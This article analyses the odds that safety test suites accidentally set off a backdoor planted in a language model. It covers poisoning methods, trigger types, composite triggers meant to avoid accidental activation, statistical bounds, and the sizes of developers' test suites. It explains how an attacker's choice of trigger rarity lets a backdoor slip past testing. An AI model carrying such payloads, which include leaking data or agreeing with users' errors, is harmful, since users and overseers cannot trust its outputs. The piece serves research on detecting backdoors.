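# How the choice of trigger affects the odds that safety tests set off a planted backdoor by accident

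## Planted backdoors and what it means for a test to set one off

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the model's input meets a particular condition. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the payload. On other inputs, the model works much as its owner expects.

In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. The trained classifier gave the attackers' label to any picture that carried the patch. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts this attack, BadNets, as the first backdoor attack. Later attacks targeted text classifiers, with inserted words as triggers, and then language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word)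 at a time. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists payloads such as compliance with harmful requests, slanted sentiment and exploitable code.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a planted backdoor. Khilar fine-tunes a small open language model, training it a little further on a narrow task. The model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user says they think the answer is Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, when the user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with the user's mistake is the payload. Nothing in the model's ordinary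 answers points to the phrase, so a tester trying to find it by asking questions would have to guess it.

Khilar's backdoor enters through the training data, a route known as data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The other route, which NIST calls model poisoning, is to alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, describe one such method, BadEdit, which ties a rare token to a chosen output by changing a small part of the weights.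 A company that downloads a model from a third party and builds on it can inherit a backdoor planted either way. The route hardly matters to the company's testers, because they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

### The rates that describe a backdoor

An attacker wants a backdoor to have both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload, and it is close to 100 per cent for a working backdoor like Khilar's. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, and what counts as correct depends on the payload. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switches a model from English to German, so their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered texts that do not change language.

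Neither number covers inputs that only resemble the trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, noticed this gap in work on film reviews. Their trigger was a long, bland sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema. Reviews containing only part of that sentence often set off the backdoor too, and such phrases are common in real reviews. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, the false triggered rate. Other papers use the term false positive rate. Both are forms of the false activation rate, which is the share of inputs without a deliberately inserted trigger that produce the payload.

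Published figures under these names do not always have the same denominator. Yang and colleagues put fragments of the trigger into clean reviews and counted how many flipped, so their rate covers only inputs that already contain a near match. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) instead counts payloads across 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. A backdoor could have a high rate on the first measure and a very low one on the second, because near matches are scarce in general queries. Souly and colleagues report the complement of the first measure as near-trigger accuracy, the share of near matches on which the model behaves normally. A near-trigger accuracy of 90 per cent means that one near match in ten produces the payload.

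An ordinary test question may contain the exact trigger by chance. If the payload then appears, this counts as a false activation, even though the backdoor worked as the attacker intended.

### Trigger, payload, recognition

Testing reveals a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger or something close to it, the payload appears in the output, and a person or automatic grader recognises the payload as a sign of something wrong. The input may fail to produce the payload, and the person or grader may not recognise the payload when it appears.

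A model can receive an input that contains the trigger and still behave normally. *SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a method for detecting backdoors while a model is running, calls these cases non-firing triggers. They were rare in its main experiments, where the attacks worked almost every time. They matter more for weak backdoors and those that fire on only some inputs containing the trigger.

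The payload can also appear without the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes image-recognition backdoors triggered by objects such as sunglasses or a bandana. Many other accessories also set off the bandana backdoor. The paper points out that such accidents could make a model's owner suspicious, even during training or validation, and lead the owner to look for the backdoor and remove it.

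A test can set off the payload without anyone noticing. Khilar's model gets about 12 in 100 questions wrong even without the trigger. If a tester asks it a thousand questions and one happens to set off the payload, the number of wrong answers rises from about 120 to about 121, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. Anyone who read the transcript would notice gibberish in the middle of a geography quiz, but a grader that records only right and wrong answers would count it as another error.

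Accidental activation means that a test input sets off the payload when nobody was looking for the trigger, whether or not the tester notices. The activation helps testers only if they recognize it, which depends far more on the payload than on the trigger.

### When ordinary instructions look like triggers

A sceptic can object that on this account every language model is full of backdoors. In a post on the LessWrong forum, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a model that replies in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is placed before a text. A condition in the input switches on a behaviour, and they grant that this is, mechanically, more or less what a backdoor is. The German-switching model of Souly and colleagues makes the comparison sharper, because an ordinary model asked to continue in German would produce much the same output.

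The objection is sound, and it has a formal version. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that nobody can tell backdoors from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Some cases fall in between. The detection method in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) flagged three abusive words as triggers in a classifier, though no attacker had planted them. The words influenced the classifier's output because of bias in the training data. Researchers call such cases natural backdoors.

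"Respond Spanish:" differs from a planted trigger because the user wants the reply in Spanish. Counting activations therefore requires a standard for unwanted behaviour, which has to be based on what the model's owner and users would accept. A natural backdoor can produce behaviour that fails this standard even though nobody planted it. A test that finds one reveals a fault in the model but is not evidence of an attacker.

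Hughes and colleagues go further and claim that defence is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. This seems too strong for accidental activation. If the backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, anyone reading the output can see that something is wrong without knowing the attacker's aims. Their claim is more plausible for a payload such as agreeing with the user's mistakes, because a tester who is not measuring agreement is unlikely to notice it.

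### Stumbling on a trigger and searching for one

Their claim fits deliberate search better, because a search needs something to score its attempts against. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues attached candidate strings, including 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, to harmful requests and recorded which ones made the model comply. The planted token scored high in most of the backdoored models, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted, so even a search that produces the payload may not identify the trigger. Other searches use optimisation to reconstruct the most likely trigger, which NIST lists among the standard defences. Khilar looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model.

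Ordinary testing doesn't search for triggers. Someone writing a geography benchmark chooses words to ask about geography, and if a question contains a trigger, that is a coincidence. The same is true of most red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. A red-teamer may type very odd things, but hitting a trigger is still an accident unless the aim is to find one.

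How likely the accident is depends first of all on what kind of thing the trigger is. Existing classifications serve other purposes. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates syntactic triggers, which are patterns in the wording, from semantic ones, which lie in the meaning. Chen and colleagues call an attack "triggerless" when a topic or a style sets it off, although by the definition used above a topic is a trigger like any other. For the odds of an accident, it helps to sort triggers by what would have to turn up in a test input:

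- **Rare strings.** Yang and colleagues used the letters "cf" as a trigger in film reviews. "Quartz ledger:" belongs here as well. Both of its words are in the dictionary, but people hardly ever write them in that order with a colon after them.
- **Ordinary words and phrases.** The sentence about a trip to the cinema is one of these. Every part of it is normal English, and a reviewer might write something close to it unprompted.
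- **Dates and topics.** In an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection, which Chen and colleagues describe, the trigger is any instruction about a chosen subject, for example Joe Biden. No particular wording is necessary. A trigger could likewise be a date or a year that the input mentions.
- **Features of the situation.** Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained models to misbehave once the input reaches a certain length, whatever it is about.

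Attackers can also combine conditions. In the Composite Backdoor Attack, the payload appears only when several keys occur at once in different parts of the prompt. Chen and colleagues note that this sharply reduces accidental activations.

### Who brings the trigger about

Triggers can also be divided, regardless of family, into attacker-supplied and self-occurring ones. The attacker must put an attacker-supplied trigger into the input when the model is in use. A self-occurring trigger arises in ordinary use without any action by the attacker. The same condition can be either, as Wen and colleagues show with input length. In their first scenario, the user is the attacker or an accomplice and deliberately submits a text of the right length. In their second, an innocent user keeps talking until the accumulated conversation crosses the length threshold, and the model may then send private information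 to the attacker. They present the second scenario as a proof of concept and do not claim that it works reliably.

An attacker who will supply the trigger in person can make it as strange as they like, since no one else needs to type it. NIST includes rarity in its definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, saying that the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to be effective, so that users do not become suspicious. A self-occurring trigger, however, must be common enough for users to produce it unprompted. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors in search queries as the trigger because users already make them, but acknowledges that a trigger that occurs too often would give the backdoor away.

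Tests that imitate real use will catch a self-occurring trigger only if they include the feature that acts as the trigger. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), that feature is the voice of one particular person speaking to a speech-recognition model. New, unaltered speech from that person is enough to set off the backdoor, and the trigger does not show up in a transcript. That person would get the payload repeatedly, but testers may never see it if their recordings do not include that voice.

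### What a clean result is worth

A clean test result is evidence against a backdoor only to the extent that the tests could have set it off, which depends on how often the trigger occurs in the test inputs and on how many inputs there are. Suppose a laboratory puts ten thousand questions to Khilar's model and none of them contains "Quartz ledger:" or anything like it. The results would look clean whether or not anyone had planted the backdoor, so they are not evidence either way. If the trigger were instead a word that occurs in one in ten questions, clean results would be strong evidence that the model does not have that backdoor, at least if the graders could recognise the payload.

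Selection makes the problem worse. Hughes and colleagues observe that a backdoor caught by a regular audit never reaches users, so defences are needed only for the backdoors that pass.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) shows that the choice of inputs can determine whether a test sets off a backdoor. The study planted 11 categories of backdoor through the training data and tested six models in two ways, by repeating the same prompts and by feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. Of the repeated prompts, only a request for help with lost credentials set off one particular backdoor, and that request overlapped in meaning with the trigger. A backdoor in the category "Data Breach" appeared in two models, Granite-4.0 and Mistral, when their output was fed back to them, but in no model under repeated prompts.

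## Calculating the chance that a test suite sets off a trigger

Calculating the chance of an accidental activation takes little arithmetic, but the inputs are hard to find, and for an unknown backdoor most of them are guesses.

### The activation rate of one input

Take a single test input. It contains the exact trigger with probability f, the base rate, and if it does, the payload follows with probability a, the attack success rate. Exact matches therefore contribute f·a to the chance of an activation. The input may instead contain a near match, such as a fragment of the trigger phrase or the right words in a different order. Each kind of near match turns up with some frequency g and produces the payload with some probability b. Adding these up gives the activation rate per input, q:

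q = f·a + Σ g·b

The symbol Σ stands for a sum over all the kinds of near match. In these terms, near-trigger accuracy is 1 − b.

The base rate depends on the collection of inputs as well as on the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a set of coding instructions, "please" occurs in 0.1 per cent, "function" in 15 per cent and "given" in 23 per cent. In a set of history questions, "function" would be much rarer. The attack success rate varies far less than the base rate. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* it is above 94 per cent for every combination of model and trigger, and in the main experiments of *SpecGuard* at most 0.3 per cent of the queries containing a trigger looked like clean ones. For a working backdoor, a is therefore close to 1 and hardly affects q, while f can differ between two triggers by a factor of a million or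 more.

When the trigger is a rare string, near matches can add more to q than the string itself. Suppose a phrase occurs in one input in a billion, while near matches occur in one in 10,000 and set off the payload one time in ten. The exact phrase adds at most one in a billion to q, while the near matches add one in 100,000, or ten thousand times as much. A tester who considered only the rarity of the exact phrase would greatly underestimate the chance of setting off the backdoor by accident.

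A backdoor can also activate on inputs that have no visible connection with the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) distinguishes "robust inputs", in which a slight variation of the trigger still works, from "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but on which the backdoored model's output differs from a clean model's. When that different output is the payload, the calculation should include side-effect inputs too, but nobody can list them in advance.

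Researchers who have planted a backdoor themselves can measure q directly instead of calculating it, by running the model on ordinary inputs and counting how often the payload appears. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* found rates of about 1 per cent for one-word triggers and 0.1 per cent for five-word triggers on 5,000 Alpaca queries. *MEGen* (2024), which plants backdoors by editing a model's weights, reports rates of at most 1.4 per cent across five datasets, mostly below 0.5 per cent. A sample of 5,000 queries is too small to measure much lower rates. At 0.1 per cent it yields about five payloads, and a trigger with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would most likely produce none.

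### From one input to a whole suite

One input fails to set off the backdoor with probability 1 − q. If the inputs are independent of one another, all N of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one activation is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is good whenever q is small. The product Nq is the expected number of activations, and almost everything depends on it: a trigger half as likely to go off needs twice as many tests.

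| Activation rate q | Expected activations in 100,000 inputs | Chance of at least one in 1,000 inputs | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | near certain | near certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | near certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
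| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

For a suite of 100,000 inputs, the chance of setting off the trigger falls from near certainty to almost zero as q falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Outside that range, even a bad guess at q leads to the right conclusion.

When the expected number of activations, Nq, is 1, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, as the table shows. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the two quantities as equal. Their example is a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1 per day, but about 37 per cent of days would pass without any. The expected number is a good approximation to the chance of at least one only when Nq is well below 1.

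*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to harmful outputs in general. A model that produces a harmful output in 1 in 100,000 tests on average has a 36.8 per cent chance of producing none in 100,000 independent tests. In 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, the chance is 99.5 per cent. It takes about 300,000 tests to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

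### Prompts built from one template

The formula treats every input as an independent draw. But as Kaur notes, benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, with only a name, number or subject changed between prompts.

Suppose 100,000 prompts come from 500 templates, 200 prompts to each, and the trigger is a phrase that could appear only in the fixed wording. If a template lacks the phrase, so do all 200 of its prompts, so the suite has only 500 chances to include the trigger. If each template has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the phrase, the probability of any activation is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for 100,000 independent prompts. The expected number of activations is still one, because about one such suite in 200 would have a template that contains the phrase, and that template would set off the backdoor 200 times.

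Real cases usually fall between full independence and full duplication. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how strongly prompts from the same template agree, from 0 (no more than any two prompts) to 1 (completely). The divisor is called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Kish. Kaur's example has 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, so the effective count is 29 per cent of the nominal count. In the suite of 500 templates, ρ = 0.1 would leave about 4,800 effective prompts and a 4.7 per cent chance of an activation. Kaur warns that putting N_eff into the formula for independent trials gives only a rough answer, since the design effect is a correction to the variance. However, clustering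 always makes it more likely that the suite produces no activations.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty), so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error nearly doubled, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

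These corrections apply to scores. Prompts that contain a trigger can cluster quite differently, so a suite's effective size depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a topic, it appears in all ten translations of an MGSM problem or in none, so the benchmark has 250 chances to set it off. If the trigger is a phrase in one of the ten languages, only the 250 prompts in that language could contain it. If it is a number that the test writers vary from prompt to prompt, it may barely cluster.

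Red-team sessions raise a similar problem. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. That seems too strict for accidental activation, because each message adds some new words. But the messages share a goal and much of their vocabulary, so they count as fewer than a hundred independent trials.

### More answers to the same prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers often collect several answers to each prompt. Miller separates the uncertainty in a benchmark score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the second part. Similarly, repeating a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger doesn't make the test suite any more likely to contain it.

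Repeating a prompt does uncover other kinds of rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 per cent got at least one. The model already had a small chance of giving those replies. Without its trigger, however, a backdoored model may be no more likely than a clean model to produce the payload. If so, enough sampling would eventually produce the payload from either model, and the tester could not use it to identify the backdoored one.

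Sampling more answers to each prompt helps when the trigger is present but unreliable. If the payload appears in 1 per cent of the answers to a prompt that contains the trigger, a single answer probably won't include it, but a hundred answers have a 63 per cent chance of including it at least once. Repetition can therefore make up for a low value of a, but it does not change f.

Reports do not always distinguish the number of prompts from the number of answers. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that used 328 prompts and collected five answers to each, or 1,640 answers in total. A calculation of the chance that the test included a particular trigger should use 328, or a smaller number if the prompts overlap.

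### The chance that somebody notices

Let r be the probability that a person or grader recognises an activation. If recognition is independent for each activation, r multiplies the rate q, and the chance of at least one recognised activation is 1 − (1 − qr)^N. With 100,000 inputs, q at 1 in 100,000 and r at 10 per cent, that chance is 9.5 per cent, compared with a 63 per cent chance of at least one activation, recognised or not.

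The chances of noticing each activation are probably not independent either. An automatic grader applies the same rule every time, so if it misses a payload once, it will probably always miss it. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000, so that the suite produces about a hundred activations. If each activation has an independent 10 per cent chance of being noticed, discovery is practically certain. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the grader's rule covers this payload, the chance of discovery is about 10 per cent, and more activations don't raise it.

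Kaur says that only more sensitive scoring can make a very rare harm detectable with a fixed number of tests. A judge that also flags borderline answers records more events from the same prompts, but it raises more false alarms. Khilar's model also makes ordinary mistakes, so a rule that flagged every wrong answer would flag a clean model about as often as a backdoored one. Kaur shows that a procedure that flags safe and unsafe models at equal rates provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high the rates are.

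### Reading a clean result backwards

When a suite has produced no activations, the same formula gives an upper limit on q. The chance of no activations is about e^(−Nq), which falls to 5 per cent when Nq reaches 3, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 3/N. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. The limit is about 1 in 33,000 for 100,000 independent inputs and 1 in 174 for AdvBench's 520. If graders recognise only a share r of activations, the limit rises to 3/(Nr), and clustering raises it further.

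A low limit on q does not show that the model is safe from an attacker who knows the trigger. The rate q depends on both how often the trigger appears in the tests (f) and how likely the model is to produce its payload when it does (a). If the tests almost never contain the trigger, q is tiny even for a model that produces its payload every time the trigger appears. An attacker who types in the trigger raises f to 1 and gets the payload with probability a, which the tests have not limited.

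Kaur points out that the inputs that cause any given kind of harm could make up almost none of the tests and almost all of actual use. A clean test result therefore puts an upper bound on harm in use only if something links the tests to that use. There is evidence that the link is weak. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

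### How much belief should change

A limit on q is also not enough to estimate how likely the model is to have a backdoor. That requires a prior, an estimate of this probability made before the tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models, or 1 per cent, have a particular backdoor, and the tests have a 63 per cent chance of activating and showing it. The tests expose 63 of the backdoored models. The other 37 pass, along with all 9,900 clean models (assuming no false alarms), so 37 of the 9,937 models that pass, or about 0.37 per cent, have the backdoor. If the tests had only a 1 per cent chance of showing it, 99 of the 100 backdoored models would pass, and the figure would be 0.99 per cent, almost the same as the prior.

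Kaur's sample sizes for changing belief are larger than a test for a backdoor needs, because Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, halving its odds takes 138,629 clean tests. When the alternative is no backdoor at all, about 69,000 clean tests on independent inputs would halve the odds.

The formula can also give implausibly low probabilities. If the activation rate q is 1 in 10,000 and the graders flag nothing in 100,000 inputs, a 1 per cent prior probability of a backdoor falls to less than one in two million. That holds only if the tester is certain of q and of the graders. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the graders cannot recognise this payload, five of every 100 backdoored models will pass even when the tests trigger the backdoor. The probability then cannot fall below about 1 in 2,000, however many more tests are run with the same graders.

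A laboratory could replace some of these guesses by testing what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its own model and see whether the usual test suite exposes it. This would give a measured rate for that trigger and payload, though not necessarily for the attacker's.

The choice of trigger matters most when the tester doesn't know which kind to expect. Suppose 50 of the 100 backdoored models have a trigger that the tests are almost sure to set off, and the other 50 have one that the tests set off 1 per cent of the time. A clean result rules out nearly all of the first 50 but almost none of the others. The overall probability that the model has a backdoor falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and almost all of that remaining probability comes from triggers that more tests of the same sort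 would also miss.

### Reach and exposure

An attacker cannot always make f as small as they like. Tests are unlikely to set off a very rare self-occurring trigger, but users will seldom set it off either, so it is of little use to the attacker. Users will set off a more common trigger more often, but so will tests that resemble the targeted use, at about the same rate.

How common a trigger must be to be useful to an attacker depends on how heavily the model is used. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these prompts, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If the failure were a planted payload, the attacker would get about a hundred activations, with a 1 per cent risk that testing would set it off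 by accident. This is possible because models receive far more prompts in deployment than in testing, and the difference is greatest for the most heavily used models.

If the attacker wants to reach only one firm, which sends 10,000 messages a month, a trigger found in one message in a hundred million is too rare to be useful. A trigger found in one message in a hundred would produce about a hundred payloads a month, but 300 test messages like the firm's own would have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off. In a general suite where only one test input in 10,000 resembles the firm's messages, f falls to 1 in a million, and 100,000 tests have only a 9.5 per cent chance. Whether the trade-off protects anyone therefore depends on whether the tests include the use that the attacker has in mind.

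An attacker-supplied trigger largely avoids the trade-off. Tests can still set it off through coincidence, near matches and side effects, and the chance of this can be considerable. Even at the 0.1 per cent rate that *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured for its longest triggers, 100,000 queries like Alpaca's would activate the backdoor about a hundred times. A large suite of ordinary questions would almost certainly set off those backdoors, though a grader that looked only at the answers might not notice an agent leaking data.

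*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a case in between. The trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer, and the attacker steers the conversation until the model writes it. According to the paper, the word should be rare in ordinary conversation, to prevent accidental activation, but likely once the conversation turns to certain subjects. The paper counts word frequencies in three large collections of chatbot conversations, in which "the" appears in 93 to 99.5 per cent of entries. A test suite with many conversations on the right subjects could set off this kind of trigger far more often than the word's overall frequency suggests.

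### Forecasting from near misses

So far each test has counted as a yes or a no. Even when every result is a no, the tests can still be informative if some came close to a yes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployment from much smaller test sets.

The method starts by estimating an elicitation probability for each test prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Each probability p is converted to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. The ten highest scores are then plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of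 prompts than the one tested. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tried, 72 per cent did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the worst prompts continue a trend visible among the less bad ones. A sharp trigger satisfies neither assumption well. An attacker who supplies the trigger in deployment changes the distribution. Even if the trigger occurs naturally at the same low rate in both, a test set without it contains only prompts on which the model behaves normally. Their scores may fit a line well, and that line may predict a one-in-a-million chance of the payload on the worst of a million prompts, even though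 a prompt containing the trigger produces the payload almost every time.

Schwarzer and Niekum studied a close analogue of a planted backdoor, though neither they nor Jones and colleagues tested a real one. Their paper shows mathematically that the forecast is too low when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input and the test set has none. In one of their experiments, a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contains none and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. They designed this experiment to make the forecast fail, so it is limited evidence about ordinary cases. They also tested real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

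Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. But the training sets included the rare kind of prompt, and a tester facing an unknown backdoor has no such examples. Schwarzer and Niekum write that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed.

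A blurred trigger might be easier to detect. If near matches raise the probability of the payload a little, and closer matches raise it more, the highest probabilities in a test set could show a trend before any test includes the exact trigger. Testers would have to measure the probability of the right payload, and the method would fail for a backdoor with high near-trigger accuracy.

Other methods try to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear in random tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that when an event is much rarer than one in n, a random sample of n almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Importance sampling instead concentrates on inputs likely to cause the event, then corrects for having favoured them. But this requires finding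 such an input first, which for a backdoor means finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton also fitted distributions to the model's internal activity and extended them to rare events, which requires no example. This did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) have since improved on the internal approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and they confirm that searches over inputs often return zero for the rarest events. Both studies used very small models and single-token outputs that the researchers had specified in advance. Any such extension also assumes that rare cases behave regularly, which *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, describes as extremely difficult to check in practice. A backdoor with a sharp trigger is a deliberate irregularity, and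 neither study tested its method on one.

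## What benchmark, red-team and agent tests contain

A trigger's base rate depends on the text the model reads during testing. A school mathematics problem is a few dozen words long, mostly about quantities. An agent, a model that carries out a task by running other programs, may read thousands of lines of code and several web pages before it finishes. The text those programs return is called tool output. Many models also receive a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. A trigger can appear in any of this text, so the number of test questions is a poor measure of how many chances a suite had to include it.

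### Questions, conversations and agent tasks

Test prompts vary greatly in length. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two sets of prompts that researchers use to rate chatbots. MT-Bench has 80 prompts with an average length of 92 tokens, and WildBench has 1,024 with an average of 499, so WildBench has 13 times as many prompts but about 70 times as much text. The odds of setting off a backdoor by accident depend more on the amount of text if the trigger is a phrase that could turn up anywhere, and more on the number of prompts if it is a topic, because a long prompt usually keeps to one subject.

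Developers also add their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the sizes of many of them. The table lists these alongside the sizes of some public benchmarks.

| Test | Inputs | What the model reads | System prompt and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 questions on 588 passages | An English passage and a question | None |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 250 problems, each in ten languages | One short problem | None |
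| MT-Bench (chat) | 80 prompts | 92 tokens on average | None |
| WildBench (chat) | 1,024 prompts | 499 tokens on average | None |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 520 prompts | One short English request | None |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 313 prompts | One English request | None |
| Anthropic: political even-handedness | 1,350 pairs of prompts | Requests from opposing political sides | With and without the claude.ai system prompt |
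| Anthropic: elections, single messages | 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts | One request | With and without the claude.ai system prompt |
| Anthropic: elections, conversations | 120 conversations from 12 scenarios | Several turns from a simulated user | With and without the claude.ai system prompt |
| Anthropic: misuse of a coding agent | 122 prompts, ten runs each | A harmful, borderline or benign request | Claude Code's system prompt and tools |
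| Anthropic: misuse of a computer | 112 tasks | A harmful task on an isolated computer | Graphical and command-line tools |
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 1,130 attacks, from 28 scenarios | A task with a hostile instruction hidden in tool output | Coding, computer and other tools |
| Anthropic: attacks on a browser agent | 129 environments, ten attempts each | Web pages that contain an attack | The Claude Cowork product's setup |
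| Anthropic: automated behavioural audit | About 3,200 sessions from about 1,600 scenarios | Up to dozens of conversations per session | Chosen by a second model, the investigator |

Many of the larger numbers come from varying a small set of material. The 1,350 pairs in the even-handedness test cover 150 topics in nine kinds of task, so a trigger that is a political topic has about 150 chances to appear. In two further tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, for a total of 10,800. The attacker can change the hostile instruction between attempts but not the task around it, so a trigger that depends on the kind of task has only 54 chances to appear. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic also used, asks about each situation twice, once with too little information to answer and once with enough, and the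 two versions share most of their words.

System prompts matter because real products nearly always have one. Anthropic ran its main harmful-request tests both without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the one for claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Businesses that build on the model write their own system prompts, with their own product names and rules, and neither set of tests would include a trigger in that wording. Without a system prompt, a date appears in the model's input only if the question mentions one. In agent tests, dates can also appear in emails, file listings and web pages.

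The automated audit has the most varied inputs. An investigator model writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and it either invents the tool output or connects the tested model to a real, isolated computer. Some coding sessions include copies of Anthropic's internal code, and 163 scenarios begin with real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company. A judge model scores each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, whatever the scenario was about, so an unexpected payload is easier to catch than in a benchmark that checks only for the right answer.

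However, the audit's user is still a language model following a scenario. Anthropic used two investigator models for Opus 5, so those two wrote most of the users' words. Anthropic also cautions that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

### How much testing developers disclose

Anthropic reports tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts for the alignment assessment of Opus 5 as a whole. Experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves. The audit is larger than it was in the spring. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, gives 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. If one session in 10,000 set off a particular trigger, 2,300 independent sessions would have a 21 per cent chance of setting it off at least once, and 3,200 would have a 27 per cent chance.

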